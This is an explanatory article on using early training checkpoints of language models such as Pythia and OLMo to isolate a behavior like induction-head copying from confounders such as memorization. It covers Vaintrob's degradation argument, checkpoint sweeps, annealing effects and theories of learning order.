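# Using early training checkpoints to isolate behaviors by how hard they are to learn

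## Checkpoints, behaviors and confounders

A checkpoint is a copy of a neural network's weights, the numbers that determine what the network computes, saved at one point during training. Developers save many checkpoints during a run, and some publish the whole series. Researchers can use the series to run the same experiment on the network after 1% of training, after 10%, and at the end.

One use of early checkpoints is to isolate a behavior. A trained language model does many things at once, and a measurement of one usually picks up others. Some behaviors appear after much less training than others, so an early checkpoint may show the behavior under study without those that would confound the measurement. Whether this works depends on how networks learn, and the evidence on that is partly recent and often incomplete.

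### Loss, gradient descent and the training step

A language model takes in text as a string of tokens (words or pieces of words) and gives a probability to every token that could come next. The loss measures how badly it does this. For a text of $N$ tokens and a model with weights $w$,

$$L(w) = -\frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N} \log p_w(x_i \mid x_1, \dots, x_{i-1}),$$

which is the average negative logarithm of the probability that the model gave to the token that actually came next. A token that the model predicted with certainty adds nothing to the sum, and a token with a probability of one half adds 0.69. Pythia, a family of open models from the research group EleutherAI, has a vocabulary of about 50,000 tokens. Spreading the probability evenly over all of them gives a loss of about 10.8, which is roughly where an untrained model starts.

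Gradient descent lowers the loss through a long series of small corrections. The training program computes the gradient of the loss, meaning how fast the loss would rise if each weight grew a little, and then moves every weight the other way:

$$w_{t+1} = w_t - \eta \, \nabla L_{B_t}(w_t).$$

Here $\eta$ is the learning rate, which sets the size of the correction, and $B_t$ is the batch, the sample of text for that step. Each correction is one training step. In practice most developers use a refinement such as Adam, which keeps running averages of past gradients and scales each weight's correction by them. *PolyPythias* (van der Wal, Lesci and colleagues, 2025) reports that Pythia's training took 143,000 steps of about 2.1 million tokens each, or 300 billion tokens in all.

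Developers save checkpoints mainly so that a run that crashes can restart from the last one. A restart needs the optimizer's running averages as well as the weights, so *LLM360* (Liu, Qiao and colleagues, 2023), a project for fully open model releases, published both. An experiment on the model's behavior needs only the weights. An early checkpoint also differs from a model deliberately trained for a short time. Most runs lower the learning rate gradually toward the end, but a checkpoint from step 10,000 of a long run was saved while the weight updates were still large.

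### Behaviors, mechanisms and circuits

A behavior is a regularity in a model's outputs, such as repeating a phrase from earlier in the text or choosing "are" over "is" after a plural subject. The mechanism is the internal computation that produces the behavior, and a circuit is a mechanism that researchers have traced to particular components of the network. To trace it, they switch a component off, or replace its output with the output it had on some other text, and measure how much a score for the behavior changes.

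The best-studied example is the induction head. Attention heads are the components of a language model that carry information from earlier positions in the text to later ones. An induction head looks for an earlier occurrence of the current token and raises the probability of the token that followed it. If "Dursley" came after "Mrs" once, it becomes more likely after the next "Mrs". Earlier work estimated that these heads form about 2.5 billion tokens into training. Van der Wal and colleagues point out that this is close to step 1,000 in Pythia, which is also where the models' answers on standard tests stop being random.

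An early checkpoint can already contain the information behind a behavior that is missing from its outputs, which makes it harder to choose a checkpoint. *Learning to Read Out* (He, Shen and colleagues, 2026) separates a model's last hidden state, the vector in which it has gathered what it computed about the text, from the readout, the matrix that turns this vector into scores for tokens. Given the words "The keys to the cabinet", the one-billion-parameter Pythia model at training step 1,000 scored the wrong "is" above "are". The fully trained model's readout, applied to the same hidden state, scored "are" higher. The readout is still changing fast at step 1,000, since in Pythia it reorganizes between about 0.4% and 1.1% of the way through training.

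### A score that mixes two behaviors

Memorization can confound a test of how a model copies. Suppose a researcher gives a model a text that contains "four score and seven years ago" and, some lines later, "four score and seven", then measures the probability the model gives to "years" as the next word. An induction head raises that probability because "years" followed "seven" the first time. But the Gettysburg Address appears many times in the training data, and a model that has memorized its opening gives "years" a high probability whether or not the phrase occurred earlier in the text. The researcher can't tell from the probability alone whether it is high because of copying or memorization.

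Here, copying is the target, the behavior under study, and recall from memory is the confounder, another behavior that changes the same measurement. These labels depend on the research question, so a researcher studying memorization would swap them. Biderman, Khan and colleagues (2026) observe in *Position*, a paper on the scientific study of training, that AI researchers often make such choices without stating them.

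The score itself is easy to correct. The researcher can delete the first occurrence of the phrase and see how much of the probability remains, or use strings of random words, which no model can have memorized. The problem is worse for someone looking for the mechanism. Suppose the model gives "years" a probability of 0.95 with both behaviors intact and 0.90 with either one alone. Switching off the induction heads then lowers the probability by only 0.05, and the researcher may conclude that they hardly matter, although they could produce nearly all of that probability on their own. A component that serves both behaviors causes the opposite error, because switching it off produces a large drop that is only partly due to copying.

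Random words also help with this, but the experiment then studies how the model copies text unlike anything it normally sees. Many behaviors also have no equivalent of random words. Because of these limits, the proposal is to weaken the model on purpose until only the target behavior is left.

The mixture also shifts during training. Biderman and colleagues cite work in which models relied less on induction heads for a task as they memorized that task in their weights. Conversely, tests of memorization can pick up general language modeling ability. In an experiment they describe, more than half of the interventions that made a model produce a memorized token relied only on components for general language modeling, and many apparent cases of memorization after a single exposure were text that a model could have rebuilt from a template.

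*Tracing Morphology, Semantics, and Divergence in Language Acquisition* (Shirin Abkenar, Fu and colleagues, 2026) encountered a confounder when studying when models learn to recognize that words differ in meaning. The prompt listed ten words and asked for very different ones, and the researchers computed the probability of each of the 120 possible sets of three. The probability of the most divergent sets rose over training, as it would if the models were learning the skill, but the probability of the other sets rose too. The ten most divergent sets ended up with close to 10/120 of the total, about what they would get if meaning had no effect. The models had mostly learned to repeat words from the list, which a plot of the divergent sets alone would not have shown.

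### Which models come with checkpoints

Pythia remains the standard model suite for this kind of work. Its models range from 14 million to 12 billion parameters (weights), and each comes with 154 checkpoints: the untrained network, steps 1, 2, 4 and so on up to 512, and every 1,000th step after that. PolyPythias adds nine training runs at each of five sizes up to 410 million parameters, for about 7,000 new checkpoints. Each new run uses a different random seed, which changes the initial weights and the composition of the batches. Together with the originals, this gives ten runs per size, so researchers can check whether a finding holds across the model family or only in one run.

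OLMo 2, a newer and larger family from the nonprofit institute Ai2, has models of 1 to 32 billion parameters. In its *OLMo* code repository, Ai2 promises checkpoints for these models at least every 1,000 steps. For the successor, *Olmo 3*, Ettinger, Bertsch and colleagues (2025) released intermediate checkpoints from every stage of development, including the later stages that turn a text predictor into an assistant. The first LLM360 models, Amber and CrystalCoder, have about 7 billion parameters each and came with 360 and 143 checkpoints, respectively.

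Studies of Pythia have found a variety of circuits forming between roughly 2 and 10 billion tokens. The number of checkpoints in that range is therefore a better guide than these counts to whether a suite is useful for studying early behaviors. The figures below are calculated from the published steps and batch sizes.

| Suite | Parameters | Usual spacing | Tokens between checkpoints | Checkpoints from 2 to 10 billion tokens |
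|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pythia | 14M to 12B | 1,000 steps | 2.1 billion | 4 |
| PolyPythias | 14M to 410M | 1,000 steps | 2.1 billion | 4 in each run |
| OLMo 2 7B | 7B | 1,000 steps, with extras | 4.2 billion | 7 |
| Amber | 7B | 1/360 of the data | 3.5 billion | 2 |
| SmolLM3 | 3B | 40,000 steps | 94 billion | 0 |

The OLMo 2 figure is partly luck. Neelectric, in *Stage clarifications*, a thread on the model-sharing site Hugging Face, noticed that the 7B model has extra checkpoints at steps such as 150, 600 and 850, while some later ones seem to be missing. An Ai2 employee answered that there was no strict rule. Olmo 3 has no checkpoints between step 0 and step 1,000, as He and colleagues found when choosing models. Shirin Abkenar and colleagues also regretted this gap, because the first signs of learning word endings appear in Pythia before 100 million tokens, or about step 50, and nobody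 outside Ai2 can look for them in Olmo 3.

Researchers also use only some of the available checkpoints, because each one takes computing time. *What do Language Models Learn and When?* (2026) used about 20 checkpoints per model, roughly one every 20 billion tokens. That spacing is reasonable for skills that take hundreds of billions of tokens to learn, but far too coarse for induction heads.

Published checkpoints need checking before use. *A Systematic Comparison of Multilingual Interpretability Methods Reveals Anisotropy-Driven Failures* (2026) leaves out 10 of 40 checkpoints of the multilingual model BLOOM because they were byte-for-byte duplicates, with no way to tell which step was the right one. Ai2 later added early checkpoints for OLMo 2 1B, one every 1,000 steps up to step 37,000, but warns on its *OLMo 2 0425 1B early training* page that these come from a rerun. The rerun started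 from the same initial weights but did not reproduce the original exactly, so comparing one of these checkpoints with the official final model means comparing two training runs.

Outsiders have almost no access to training checkpoints from the leading commercial models. Liu and colleagues surveyed fourteen earlier language models and found that seven had public intermediate checkpoints. None of the four released from July 2023 onward did (Llama 2, Qwen, Mistral and Yi). Naomi Saphra, who studies how language models change during training, said in Quanta Magazine's *To Understand AI, Watch How It Evolves* (2025) that even companies that give some access to a model's internals rarely include these checkpoints, and that access to more than one training run of a large model is rarer still. Most published evidence about checkpoints therefore comes from open models, many of them small by current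 standards.

### Explaining a model through its training

Saphra had argued for examining checkpoints two years earlier, in *Interpretability Creationism* (The Gradient, 2023). The title mocks explanations of a trained network that ignore how it developed. Saphra argued that training can leave networks with parts that have lost their function, just as evolution left humans with a tailbone, and recommended that researchers repeat any analysis of the final model on several intermediate checkpoints.

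In Saphra's example, colleagues had trained text classifiers repeatedly with different seeds and found that the results fell into clusters that generalized differently. The final models were not enough to tell whether the runs had settled into separate solutions or one cluster was merely slower and would catch up. The checkpoints showed that models near the center of either cluster became more firmly attached to it as training went on, although some others crossed over to the better cluster.

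A structure that stands out in an early checkpoint may do little for the finished model. Image classifiers, for example, have leftover neurons that respond almost exclusively to one class of image, such as cats. Networks perform better when researchers prevent these neurons from forming, even though the neurons look useful. Later work traced them to the early part of training.

In July 2023, Hoogland, Gietelink Oldenziel and colleagues turned the general idea into a narrower research program in *Towards Developmental Interpretability*. They proposed to understand a network one phase transition at a time, where a phase transition is a change in behavior or mechanism that takes up only a small part of training. They drew on singular learning theory, a branch of statistics that relates learning to the geometry of the loss. Hoogland said the main difference from Saphra's proposal was the emphasis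 on phase transitions. The founders acknowledged that the program could fail if most structure forms gradually, or if transitions are so frequent, or involve so much of the network, that following them simplifies nothing. *Differentiation and Specialization of Attention Heads via the Refined Local Learning Coefficient* (Wang, Hoogland and colleagues, 2025), a later paper from the program, follows the heads of a small two-layer model as they take on separate roles.

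In a 2026 paper, Biderman and colleagues, including Saphra, extend the claim to AI research as a whole. They argue that a model is a snapshot of a process, and that a science of AI should be able to predict from the training setup what the process will produce, then intervene in it, and eventually design it. They count induction heads as a success because researchers have followed the link between the heads and the behavior through training and across different settings. But Saphra had already conceded in 2023 that observation alone can't establish a causal claim, which still needs an experiment that changes something.

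These papers all use early checkpoints to learn how the final model developed. Researchers who want to isolate a behavior instead experiment on an early checkpoint because it is simpler than the final model. The result matters only if the final model still produces the behavior in the same way.

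## The argument for isolating a behavior in a weaker model

Dmitry Vaintrob, who writes about singular learning theory, first argued in January 2025 that researchers should repeat their experiments on deliberately weakened copies of a network. He made the argument in *Dmitry's Koan*, a blog post about precision in interpretability, the study of what networks compute internally. He started from the claim that people can interpret a network only down to some level of detail. A table of which word tends to follow the previous two or three achieves most of the reduction in loss that a large language model does, but few people would say the table explains the model. Nobody wants an explanation that covers every accident of training that left a trace in the weights, either. Repeating an experiment on progressively weaker versions of a model is a way to find the level of detail at which a result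 holds.

Readers told Vaintrob that the post tried to do too many things. A note published the next day, *Why you should try degrading NN behavior in experiments*, reduces it to a single argument.

### Two explanations for a successful intervention

Switching off components to find a mechanism nearly always makes the model worse at other things too. When it also produces the expected effect, Vaintrob sees two possible explanations. The intervention may have disrupted a real circuit and done some damage around it, or it may only have pushed the network messily toward the expected result without any such circuit existing.

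The second explanation is a serious possibility because networks have many components, most of which contribute to several behaviors. A researcher who searches for the set of components that most changes a score will usually find one. That set may consist of fragments of other circuits, and its tidy properties may come from how the researcher set up the search. The two cases look alike in the fully trained model because intervening on the components produces the effect and does damage in both.

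Vaintrob's test is to look for a weakened version of the model in which the intervention no longer costs much performance and the effect still appears. In symbols, let $M_c$ be the model at setting $c$ of some dial, where $c=0$ is an untrained network and $c=1$ is the fully trained one. Let $M_c'$ be the same model after the intervention, $S$ the score for the target behavior, and $L$ the loss on text in which the target plays no part. Then

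$$\text{effect}(c) = S(M_c) - S(M_c'), \qquad \text{cost}(c) = L(M_c') - L(M_c).$$

The test succeeds if, for some $c<1$, the intervention has a large effect and causes almost no loss of performance. A small loss is not evidence of success by itself, because an untrained network has no performance to lose.

If the weakened model is only just complex enough to contain the circuit, it has little capacity left for anything that could imitate the circuit or get tangled up with it. In the comments under the first post, Vaintrob therefore advises weakening the model as much as possible without losing the effect, and compares this to heating hydrogen gas until the molecules break up in order to study hydrogen atoms. Vaintrob calls the argument an idealized sketch. Passing the test would be evidence of a real circuit but not proof.

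### Why early checkpoints, and the doubt about them

Many procedures make a model gradually worse, and they remove confounders in different orders. Tempering, which samples random weights near the trained ones, should first remove what Vaintrob calls "small but annoying" confounders, such as memorized text. Early checkpoints should lack effects that are "hard to learn". They also have the advantage that the developer saved them without any particular experiment in mind. If a researcher instead designs the weakening so that the effect being studied survives, its survival is little evidence of anything.

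Vaintrob also wanted models at neighboring settings of the dial to have similar weights and circuits, so that a researcher can follow a circuit from one model to the next. Vaintrob gave training checkpoints as an example of models that meet this condition.

The same post expresses doubt that checkpoints can separate general behavior from memorized behavior. Networks often learn less general behaviors first and generalize later, so going back to an earlier checkpoint may remove the general behavior and leave the memorized one. A later post, *efficiency spectra and bucket of circuits cartoons*, illustrates this with a network that learns to add two numbers modulo a prime $p$, as a clock adds hours. A general method takes more complexity than memorizing one sum, but it helps with all $p^2$ possible inputs instead of just one. If training adds circuits roughly in order of increasing complexity,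 the memorized sums come first. Vaintrob reports seeing this in experiments with Nina Panickssery.

Language models partly fit the same pattern. *Don't Forget! Decomposing the Training Dynamics of Memorization in Language Models* (Eichin, Mondorf and colleagues, 2026) tracked the loss during training on passages that the final one-billion-parameter Pythia model can recite. The loss separated from that of control passages by step 256 for passages that occur more than five times in the training data, and by about step 1,000 for rarer ones. At step 10,000, where the model's score on a grammar test first leveled off, the model already predicted more than 80% of the tokens in the memorized passages. Some of that is ordinary language ability, since the figure for the controls was a little over half as high. Still, much of the memorization clearly happens before the grammar score levels off. Similarly,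 *Tracing the Representation Geometry of Language Models from Pretraining to Post-training* (2025) found that models first matched the short word sequences in their training data and later learned longer-range statistics.

But not all memorization happens early in training. Halfway through, the Pythia model could reproduce just under half of the passages that Eichin and colleagues sampled. Whether checkpoints can remove memorization therefore depends on the passage, and a researcher has to measure the order of learning instead of assuming it. Vaintrob makes a similar concession in *Memorization-generalization in practice*, writing that the link between a circuit's complexity and when it appears is "messier" than the simple picture suggests.

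### Four premises and a built-in limit

For an early checkpoint to isolate a behavior of the trained model, four things have to be true.

- The learning order is reproducible. The target comes before the confounder in other training runs too, and not only in the one at hand. Without this, an experiment can still succeed on a single run, but the result may be a fact about one random seed.
- There is a gap, a stretch of training in which the target is present and the confounder is not. If both grow slowly and side by side, no checkpoint has one without the other.
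- Continuity holds, meaning that the target uses the same mechanism at the early checkpoint and in the trained model. Otherwise the researcher has isolated something real that no longer exists.
- The early checkpoint has few behaviors that the trained model lacks. Vaintrob's note assumes that a good degradation contains a subset of the original circuits and adds little of its own.

Forgetting casts doubt on the last premise. Biderman and colleagues cite findings that models take in passages most readily about 10% to 20% of the way through training and gradually forget earlier data unless it appears again. An early checkpoint may therefore recite passages that the final model can't, so using it would replace one confounder with another.

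Even if all four premises hold, a checkpoint sweep removes only confounders that the network learned after the target. Confounders learned earlier remain in every checkpoint that contains the target. Vaintrob accepts that some phenomena cannot be purified because they have confounders learned both before and after them, and suggests combining checkpoints with tempering in such cases.

The Gettysburg Address is probably a poor choice for studying copying without recall, because Pythia's loss on frequently repeated passages begins to fall well before induction heads form. Passages that the model memorizes late would work better. Recall of famous passages should be easier to isolate, since copying develops later and an earlier checkpoint may lack it.

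### How to run a checkpoint sweep

The argument leads to a procedure with five steps.

1. Choose checkpoints. Start with a few that span the whole run, including the final model, then add every available one around the point where the target appears.
2. Measure the target and the confounder separately at each checkpoint. In the copying example, random words test the target, and a passage without its earlier occurrence tests recall.
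3. Apply the same intervention at each checkpoint, along with a control such as switching off equally many randomly chosen heads.
4. Compare the effect on the target with the cost on unrelated text.
5. Repeat the sweep on runs with other random seeds.

The neighboring checkpoints in step 1 matter because a model's behavior can change abruptly between checkpoints. *Generalization Dynamics of LM Pre-training* (Wen, Wu et al., 2026) tested Olmo 3 32B on subtraction problems whose example answers happened to run 1, 2, 3 and so on. The next problem broke the pattern, so the model had to do the arithmetic instead of continuing the count. It got 81% right after 2.17 trillion tokens of training, 0% after 2.19 trillion and 81.7% after 2.21 trillion, although its scores on common benchmarks were stable over training. A researcher who used only the middle checkpoint would have concluded that the model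 hadn't learned the skill. The result also weakens Vaintrob's assumption that nearby checkpoints implement similar circuits, at least for checkpoints 20 billion tokens apart, though a single further training step changed almost nothing.

This example applies the procedure to copying, with passages that the model memorizes late in training. All the numbers are invented. The first four columns after the step give the average probability of the correct next word, and the "cost" column gives the rise in loss on text without repeated phrases.

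| Training step | Copying random words | Recall alone | Repeated passage | Repeated passage, induction heads off | Effect | Cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 512 | 0.02 | 0.01 | 0.03 | 0.03 | 0.00 | 0.00 |
| 3,000 | 0.60 | 0.03 | 0.62 | 0.04 | 0.58 | 0.01 |
| 20,000 | 0.80 | 0.45 | 0.86 | 0.48 | 0.38 | 0.05 |
| 143,000 | 0.90 | 0.90 | 0.95 | 0.90 | 0.05 | 0.12 |

The last row is the misleading case from the Gettysburg example, where the heads look unimportant. At step 3,000, switching them off removes nearly all of the probability with almost no other effect. Recall can't explain the score at that step, because recall alone reaches only 0.03. If switching off random heads at the same step lowers the score by, say, 0.02, general damage can't explain the drop either. By step 20,000, recall accounts for much more of the score, since the model reaches 0.48 without the heads.

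This establishes what the heads do at step 3,000. To check whether they do the same in the final model, the researcher can switch them off there and test copying on random words. A fall from 0.90 to near zero would mean that the heads still do the copying and that recall had masked their effect. If the score stayed near 0.90, the model would have some other way of copying by then.

Other sweeps will look different, and some results leave both of Vaintrob's explanations standing.

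| Pattern across checkpoints | What it would show |
|---|---|
| The effect is large throughout, and the cost is much lower early on | Good evidence for a real circuit in the early model, and for the trained model if continuity holds |
| The effect is large early and small at the end | A later behavior hides the circuit, or training has replaced it |
| The target is present early, but the intervention affects it only late | The mechanism changed, or the late effect came from a messy push |
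| The target and the effect disappear together | The checkpoint is too early to say anything about the intervention |
| The effect and the cost are both large at every checkpoint | Either explanation is possible, and the circuit may share components with an older behavior |
| Results differ between neighboring checkpoints or between seeds | The mechanism or the learning order is unstable, so no single checkpoint is a safe basis for a conclusion |

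### Raw and annealed checkpoints

A practical flaw of intermediate checkpoints is that they differ from the final model in more than the amount of text seen. They also haven't gone through annealing, the lowering of the learning rate toward the end of a run.

*Understanding Warmup-Stable-Decay Learning Rates* (2024) describes the loss as a river valley. Training makes slow progress along the river while random differences between batches throw the weights from one steep wall to the other. Let $y$ be the displacement from the valley floor and $H$ the curvature of the walls. For a small, constant learning rate $\eta$,

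$$\mathbb{E}\left[y^\top H y\right] \approx \frac{d\,\eta\,\sigma^2}{2},$$

where $d$ is the number of steep directions and $\sigma^2$ the variance of the noise. The extra loss from sitting above the floor is half of this quantity, so halving the learning rate roughly halves it. Annealing lets the weights settle without moving them much farther along the river.

In a checkpoint sweep, this extra noise can make a behavior look absent when the network has already learned most of it. This is a nuisance when the behavior is the target, but it is more serious when the behavior is the confounder, because the researcher then sees a gap between the two that doesn't exist.

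Raw loss is a poor measure of a model's progress. In *2 OLMo 2 Furious* (2025), Ai2 compared four learning rates and found that the higher ones did better at first and then fell behind. It then took checkpoints at 300 billion tokens and lowered the learning rate to zero over another 50 or 100 billion, after which the training losses were equivalent. *ZEMA* (2026), a paper on a new optimizer, accordingly warns that its mid-run results are not comparable with those of a run that finished at the same point.

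A model's abilities may change a lot between checkpoints, but the cause is hard to identify. *How2Everything* (2026) tested models on writing how-to instructions, and OLMo 2 7B scored 10.43 at its last checkpoint before the final stage of pretraining and 22.29 after that stage. The final stage both lowers the learning rate to zero and switches to a different mix of data, so the scores aren't enough to tell how much each contributed to the gain.

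Researchers can't correct for this by subtracting a constant. *Deriving Scaling Laws for OpenEuroLLM Models* (2026) found that annealing generally lowered the loss more at higher learning rates and smaller batch sizes, and consistently more for larger models. In *Scaling Inherently Interpretable Language Models*, Madsen, Ismail and colleagues (2026) tried a correction that needed little compute, but the results were inconsistent, so they annealed every checkpoint separately.

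Their paper also compares measures of the models' internals before and after annealing. The models have a built-in layer of concepts, some with human labels and some without. Three of the four measures hardly changed, including how well the labeled concepts matched related words. The fourth, the statistical dependence between the labeled and unlabeled concepts, fell by a factor of 3 to 10. The learning rate may not have caused the drop, because the annealing stage also limited how many concepts could be active and stopped giving the models the correct labels. These results are mildly reassuring about raw checkpoints, but none of the four measures the effect of switching off a circuit.

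Annealing has its own problems. Madsen and colleagues use the last 20% of a run for the decay, so annealing a checkpoint the same way adds a quarter to its training. For Pythia at step 3,000, that would be about 1.6 billion more tokens, most of the training between that checkpoint and the next, and the confounder could appear during the decay. The final model also never passed through the annealed state, so the annealed model is weaker evidence about continuity. Restarting training properly requires the optimizer's running averages, which Pythia's developers did not release. Eichin and colleagues had to estimate some of them from fresh samples of training data and leave out the rest.

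Averaging the weights of several neighboring checkpoints takes less compute than decaying the learning rate. NVIDIA did this while training *Nemotron 3 Super* (2026), whose individual checkpoints gave noisy benchmark scores while the learning rate was constant. The averaged checkpoints were stronger, but their advantage shrank once the learning rate began to decay. *When, Where and Why to Average Weights?* (2025) found that averaging comes close to a faster decay but can't fully replace one, even with careful tuning. Wen and colleagues merged five consecutive Olmo 3 checkpoints, which reduced the jumps but did not eliminate them. For a sweep, all the averaged checkpoints would have to lie inside the gap, and Pythia has few that early in training.

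The raw checkpoint is the better choice for the intervention, since the final model developed from it. A short anneal is most useful for checking whether the raw checkpoint has partly learned the confounder without showing it. If the confounder appears after a small amount of training at a falling learning rate, the raw checkpoint probably contained most of it already.

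## What makes a behavior hard to learn

An early checkpoint can isolate a behavior only if the network learns the confounder after the behavior. Choosing a good checkpoint therefore requires some idea of why one behavior needs more training than another. A behavior can be hard to learn for several reasons, which often occur separately.

A behavior can be hard to learn for three reasons. The first is rarity. If only one training text in a million contains Welsh poetry, few training updates will improve the model's Welsh poetry, however easy the skill is. The second is complexity relative to what the network can already do. Learning to add long numbers is much easier for a network that can already add single digits. The third is a lack of signal in the gradient. Gradient descent follows only immediate improvements, so a behavior that helps only once all of its parts are in place can take very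 long to appear, even if it is common and has a short description.

Researchers can estimate how rare a behavior is by counting examples of it in the training data, if the data are public. The other two obstacles are harder to judge because they depend on the architecture, the starting weights and what the network has already learned.

### Demand and conditional complexity

*Neural Dynamics as the Composition of Quantized Units* (Minniti, Kulanthaivelu and Sproat, 2026) combines rarity and complexity in one formula. It builds on the quanta model, which Michaud and colleagues proposed in 2023 to link the learning of separate skills to how loss falls as models grow. A quantum is a reusable computation that the network acquires suddenly. Under the model's assumptions, the network either has a quantum or lacks it at any moment, and each example either needs that quantum or doesn't.

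The formula follows from counting progress per training step. Let $p_q$ be the share of examples that need quantum $q$, which Minniti and colleagues call its demand. Let $g_q$ be the average progress toward $q$ in the gradient of one such example, and $d_q$ the total progress that the network needs before $q$ works reliably. Examples that don't need $q$ push the weights in unrelated directions, so a step with learning rate $\eta$ makes progress of about $\eta\, p_q\, g_q$. The time to acquire $q$ is then

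$$T_q \approx \frac{d_q}{\eta\, p_q\, g_q} \propto \frac{\kappa_q}{p_q}, \qquad \kappa_q = \frac{d_q}{g_q}.$$

The complexity $\kappa_q$ is conditional because both $d_q$ and $g_q$ depend on what the network has already learned. Minniti and colleagues give the example of a network that has to compute $x^8$. Learning this directly may be very hard, but a network that has learned to square a number can just apply that operation three times. At any point in training, the network next learns the quantum with the highest ratio of demand to conditional complexity, among those whose prerequisites it has already learned.

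They tested the formula by training a small network on 64 parity tasks. The parity of a group of bits is 1 if an odd number of them are 1, and 0 otherwise. Each task asked for the parity of a different pair of bits from a pool of 32, and the network had to discover which pair belonged to which task. The tasks were equally complex by design, but the most common appeared 64 times as often as the rarest. The network learned all 64 within 13,700 steps and tended to learn the more common ones sooner, with a rank correlation of -0.80 between a task's frequency and its learning time. Four reruns, with new starting weights or a new assignment of frequencies, gave correlations between -0.63 and -0.77.

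These correlations are strong, but a checkpoint sweep usually depends on the order in which just two behaviors are learned. Frequency is probably a good guide to that order if one behavior is ten times as common as the other, but it is little help if they are about equally common. The tasks behind these correlations were also already matched in complexity.

A network can also learn a complex feature later than a simple one even when more tasks need the complex one. In another run, each of 32 tasks combined a single bit of its own with a three-bit parity that it shared with seven other tasks. The network had learned one task's own bit by step 750, but the shared parity only by step 12,550.

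The most useful result for checkpoint sweeps comes from an experiment with parent and child tasks. In a parent task, the network had to compute the parity of a pair of bits. In its child task, the network had to combine the parent's answer with the parity of another pair, giving 0 if both were 1 and 1 otherwise. A person would expect a network to learn the parent first, since the child's definition contains it. Minniti and colleagues kept the functions the same and changed only how often each kind of task came up.

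| How often child tasks came up, relative to parents | Pairs in which the network learned the child first |
|---|---|
| 1.1 times | 0 of 96 |
| 2 times | 7 of 96 |
| 5 times | 73 of 96 |

A network can therefore sometimes learn a task without first learning what the researcher considers its prerequisite. When child tasks were five times as common, the loss curves also suggested that the network had learned each child task as a separate shortcut rather than reusing the parent task's answer. So two models can show the same behavior but compute it differently because their training data had different proportions.

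Minniti and colleagues also trained a small transformer (the type of network behind modern language models) on a less artificial task, turning numerals into English number names. They recovered candidate quanta from its checkpoints without using any information about frequency or complexity. The later quanta tended to be rarer and to have lower ratios of demand to complexity, in line with the formula. But under the all-or-nothing assumption, the quanta explained only 45% to 53% of the variation in which examples benefited from which updates, depending on the layer, while a decomposition of the same size without that assumption explained 75% to 79%. Nobody has yet tested the formula on natural language.

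The formula's main weakness in practice is that conditional complexity is difficult to measure independently. For the number names, Minniti and colleagues roughly estimated it by counting the groups of weights involved in learning a quantum, which is possible only after the quantum has been learned. Without a better measure, the formula predicts the order in which two behaviors are learned only when their complexities are similar or their frequencies are very different.

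### Learning times in a linear network

Theorists can calculate learning times exactly for one kind of network. *Exact solutions to the nonlinear dynamics of learning* (Saxe, McClelland and Ganguli, 2013) studies networks that multiply their input by one weight matrix and then by another, with nothing nonlinear in between. These networks can represent only linear functions, but their training is nonlinear because the output depends on the product of the two matrices.

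The data contain a set of independent patterns, or modes, each linking a combination of inputs to a combination of outputs. In data on the properties of living things, a strong mode might separate animals from plants and a weaker one birds from fish. Let $s$ be the size of a mode in the data, and let $b$ and $c$ be the weights that the first and second layers give it, so that the network has learned it to strength $a = bc$. If the inputs are uncorrelated with each other and the starting weights line up with the modes, every mode develops on its own. Its contribution to the loss is $\tfrac{1}{2}(s - bc)^2$, and gradient descent with small steps gives

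$$\tau \frac{db}{dt} = c\,(s - bc), \qquad \tau \frac{dc}{dt} = b\,(s - bc),$$

where $\tau$ is a unit of time that gets shorter as the learning rate rises. If both layers start out equal, they stay equal, so $a = b^2$ and

$$\tau \frac{da}{dt} = 2b \cdot \tau\frac{db}{dt} = 2a\,(s - a).$$

The factor $a$ makes learning slow at first, since each layer's gradient passes through the other layer, which is still weak. The factor $(s-a)$ brings learning to a halt as the mode nears its full size. Solving the equation for the time at which the mode reaches strength $a$ from a starting value $a_0$ gives

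$$t(a) = \frac{\tau}{2s} \ln \frac{a\,(s - a_0)}{a_0\,(s - a)}, \qquad t_{1/2} = \frac{\tau}{2s}\ln\left(\frac{s}{a_0} - 1\right),$$

where $t_{1/2}$ is the time at which the network has half-learned the mode.

If two modes of sizes 4 and 1 both start at 0.01, the stronger one is half-learned after $\tfrac{1}{8}\ln 399 \approx 0.75$ units of time and the weaker one after $\tfrac{1}{2}\ln 99 \approx 2.30$.

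| Time (in units of $\tau$) | Strong mode ($s=4$) | Weak mode ($s=1$) |
|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 12% | 3% |
| 0.75 | 50% | 4% |
| 1.2 | 97% | 10% |
| 2.3 | 100% | 50% |
| 3.5 | 100% | 92% |

A checkpoint saved at 1.2 is close to ideal if the strong mode is the target and the weak mode is the confounder, but no checkpoint works if the roles are reversed.

The gap is narrow even in this favorable case. The strong mode passes 90% at about 1.02 and the weak one passes 10% at about 1.20, so a researcher would need a checkpoint from that interval to meet both thresholds. Smaller starting weights widen the gap. When the weights start at 0.0001 instead of 0.01, it runs from about 1.60 to 3.51, roughly ten times as long. Both modes start to rise later, the weak one by much more, but each still takes as long as before to go from 10% to 90%. The width of the gap therefore depends partly on how the developer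 initialized the network.

A mode's size plays much the same role here as demand, because a pattern that occurs in more examples produces a stronger correlation. But the linear network has no counterpart to conditional complexity. Its modes don't affect one another, so learning one never makes another easier.

### Learning from saddle to saddle

Many nonlinear networks also learn in stages. *Saddle-to-Saddle Dynamics Explains A Simplicity Bias Across Neural Network Architectures* (Zhang, Saxe and Latham, 2025) offers a common explanation based on saddles, which are points where the gradient is zero but the loss still decreases in some direction. Training slows near a saddle, and the loss plateaus until the weights move away in such a direction.

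Zhang and colleagues prove that a large network contains the solutions of smaller ones. Adding a second unit with all-zero weights to the best one-unit network leaves its output unchanged. In the architectures they consider, the gradient also stays zero, though the larger network could usually do better by using the new unit. The best one-unit solution is therefore typically a saddle of the two-unit network, the best two-unit solution a saddle of the three-unit network, and so on. They also prove that some relationships between units persist through training. For example, two units with identical weights receive identical gradients and remain identical, so the network keeps behaving like a narrower one. A network that starts with small weights can follow paths that preserve such relationships from one saddle to the next, adding one or a few effective units each time.

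On this account, a function is simple if the architecture can express it with few units. The type of unit depends on the architecture. Linear networks learn solutions of increasing rank, meaning more modes. Networks with ReLU units, which output zero for negative inputs and pass positive ones through, learn functions with more and more kinks. Convolutional networks add kernels (small filters slid over an image), and attention models add heads.

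In linear networks, the stages come from the data, as in the calculation above, because strong modes grow faster than weak ones in every unit at once. In a simplified form of attention, they come from the starting weights, because heads that start larger grow faster and widen their lead. Zhang and colleagues illustrate this with the equation $dv/dt = v^2$. If one head starts at 0.02 and another at 0.01, the second has only reached about 0.02 when the first reaches 1.

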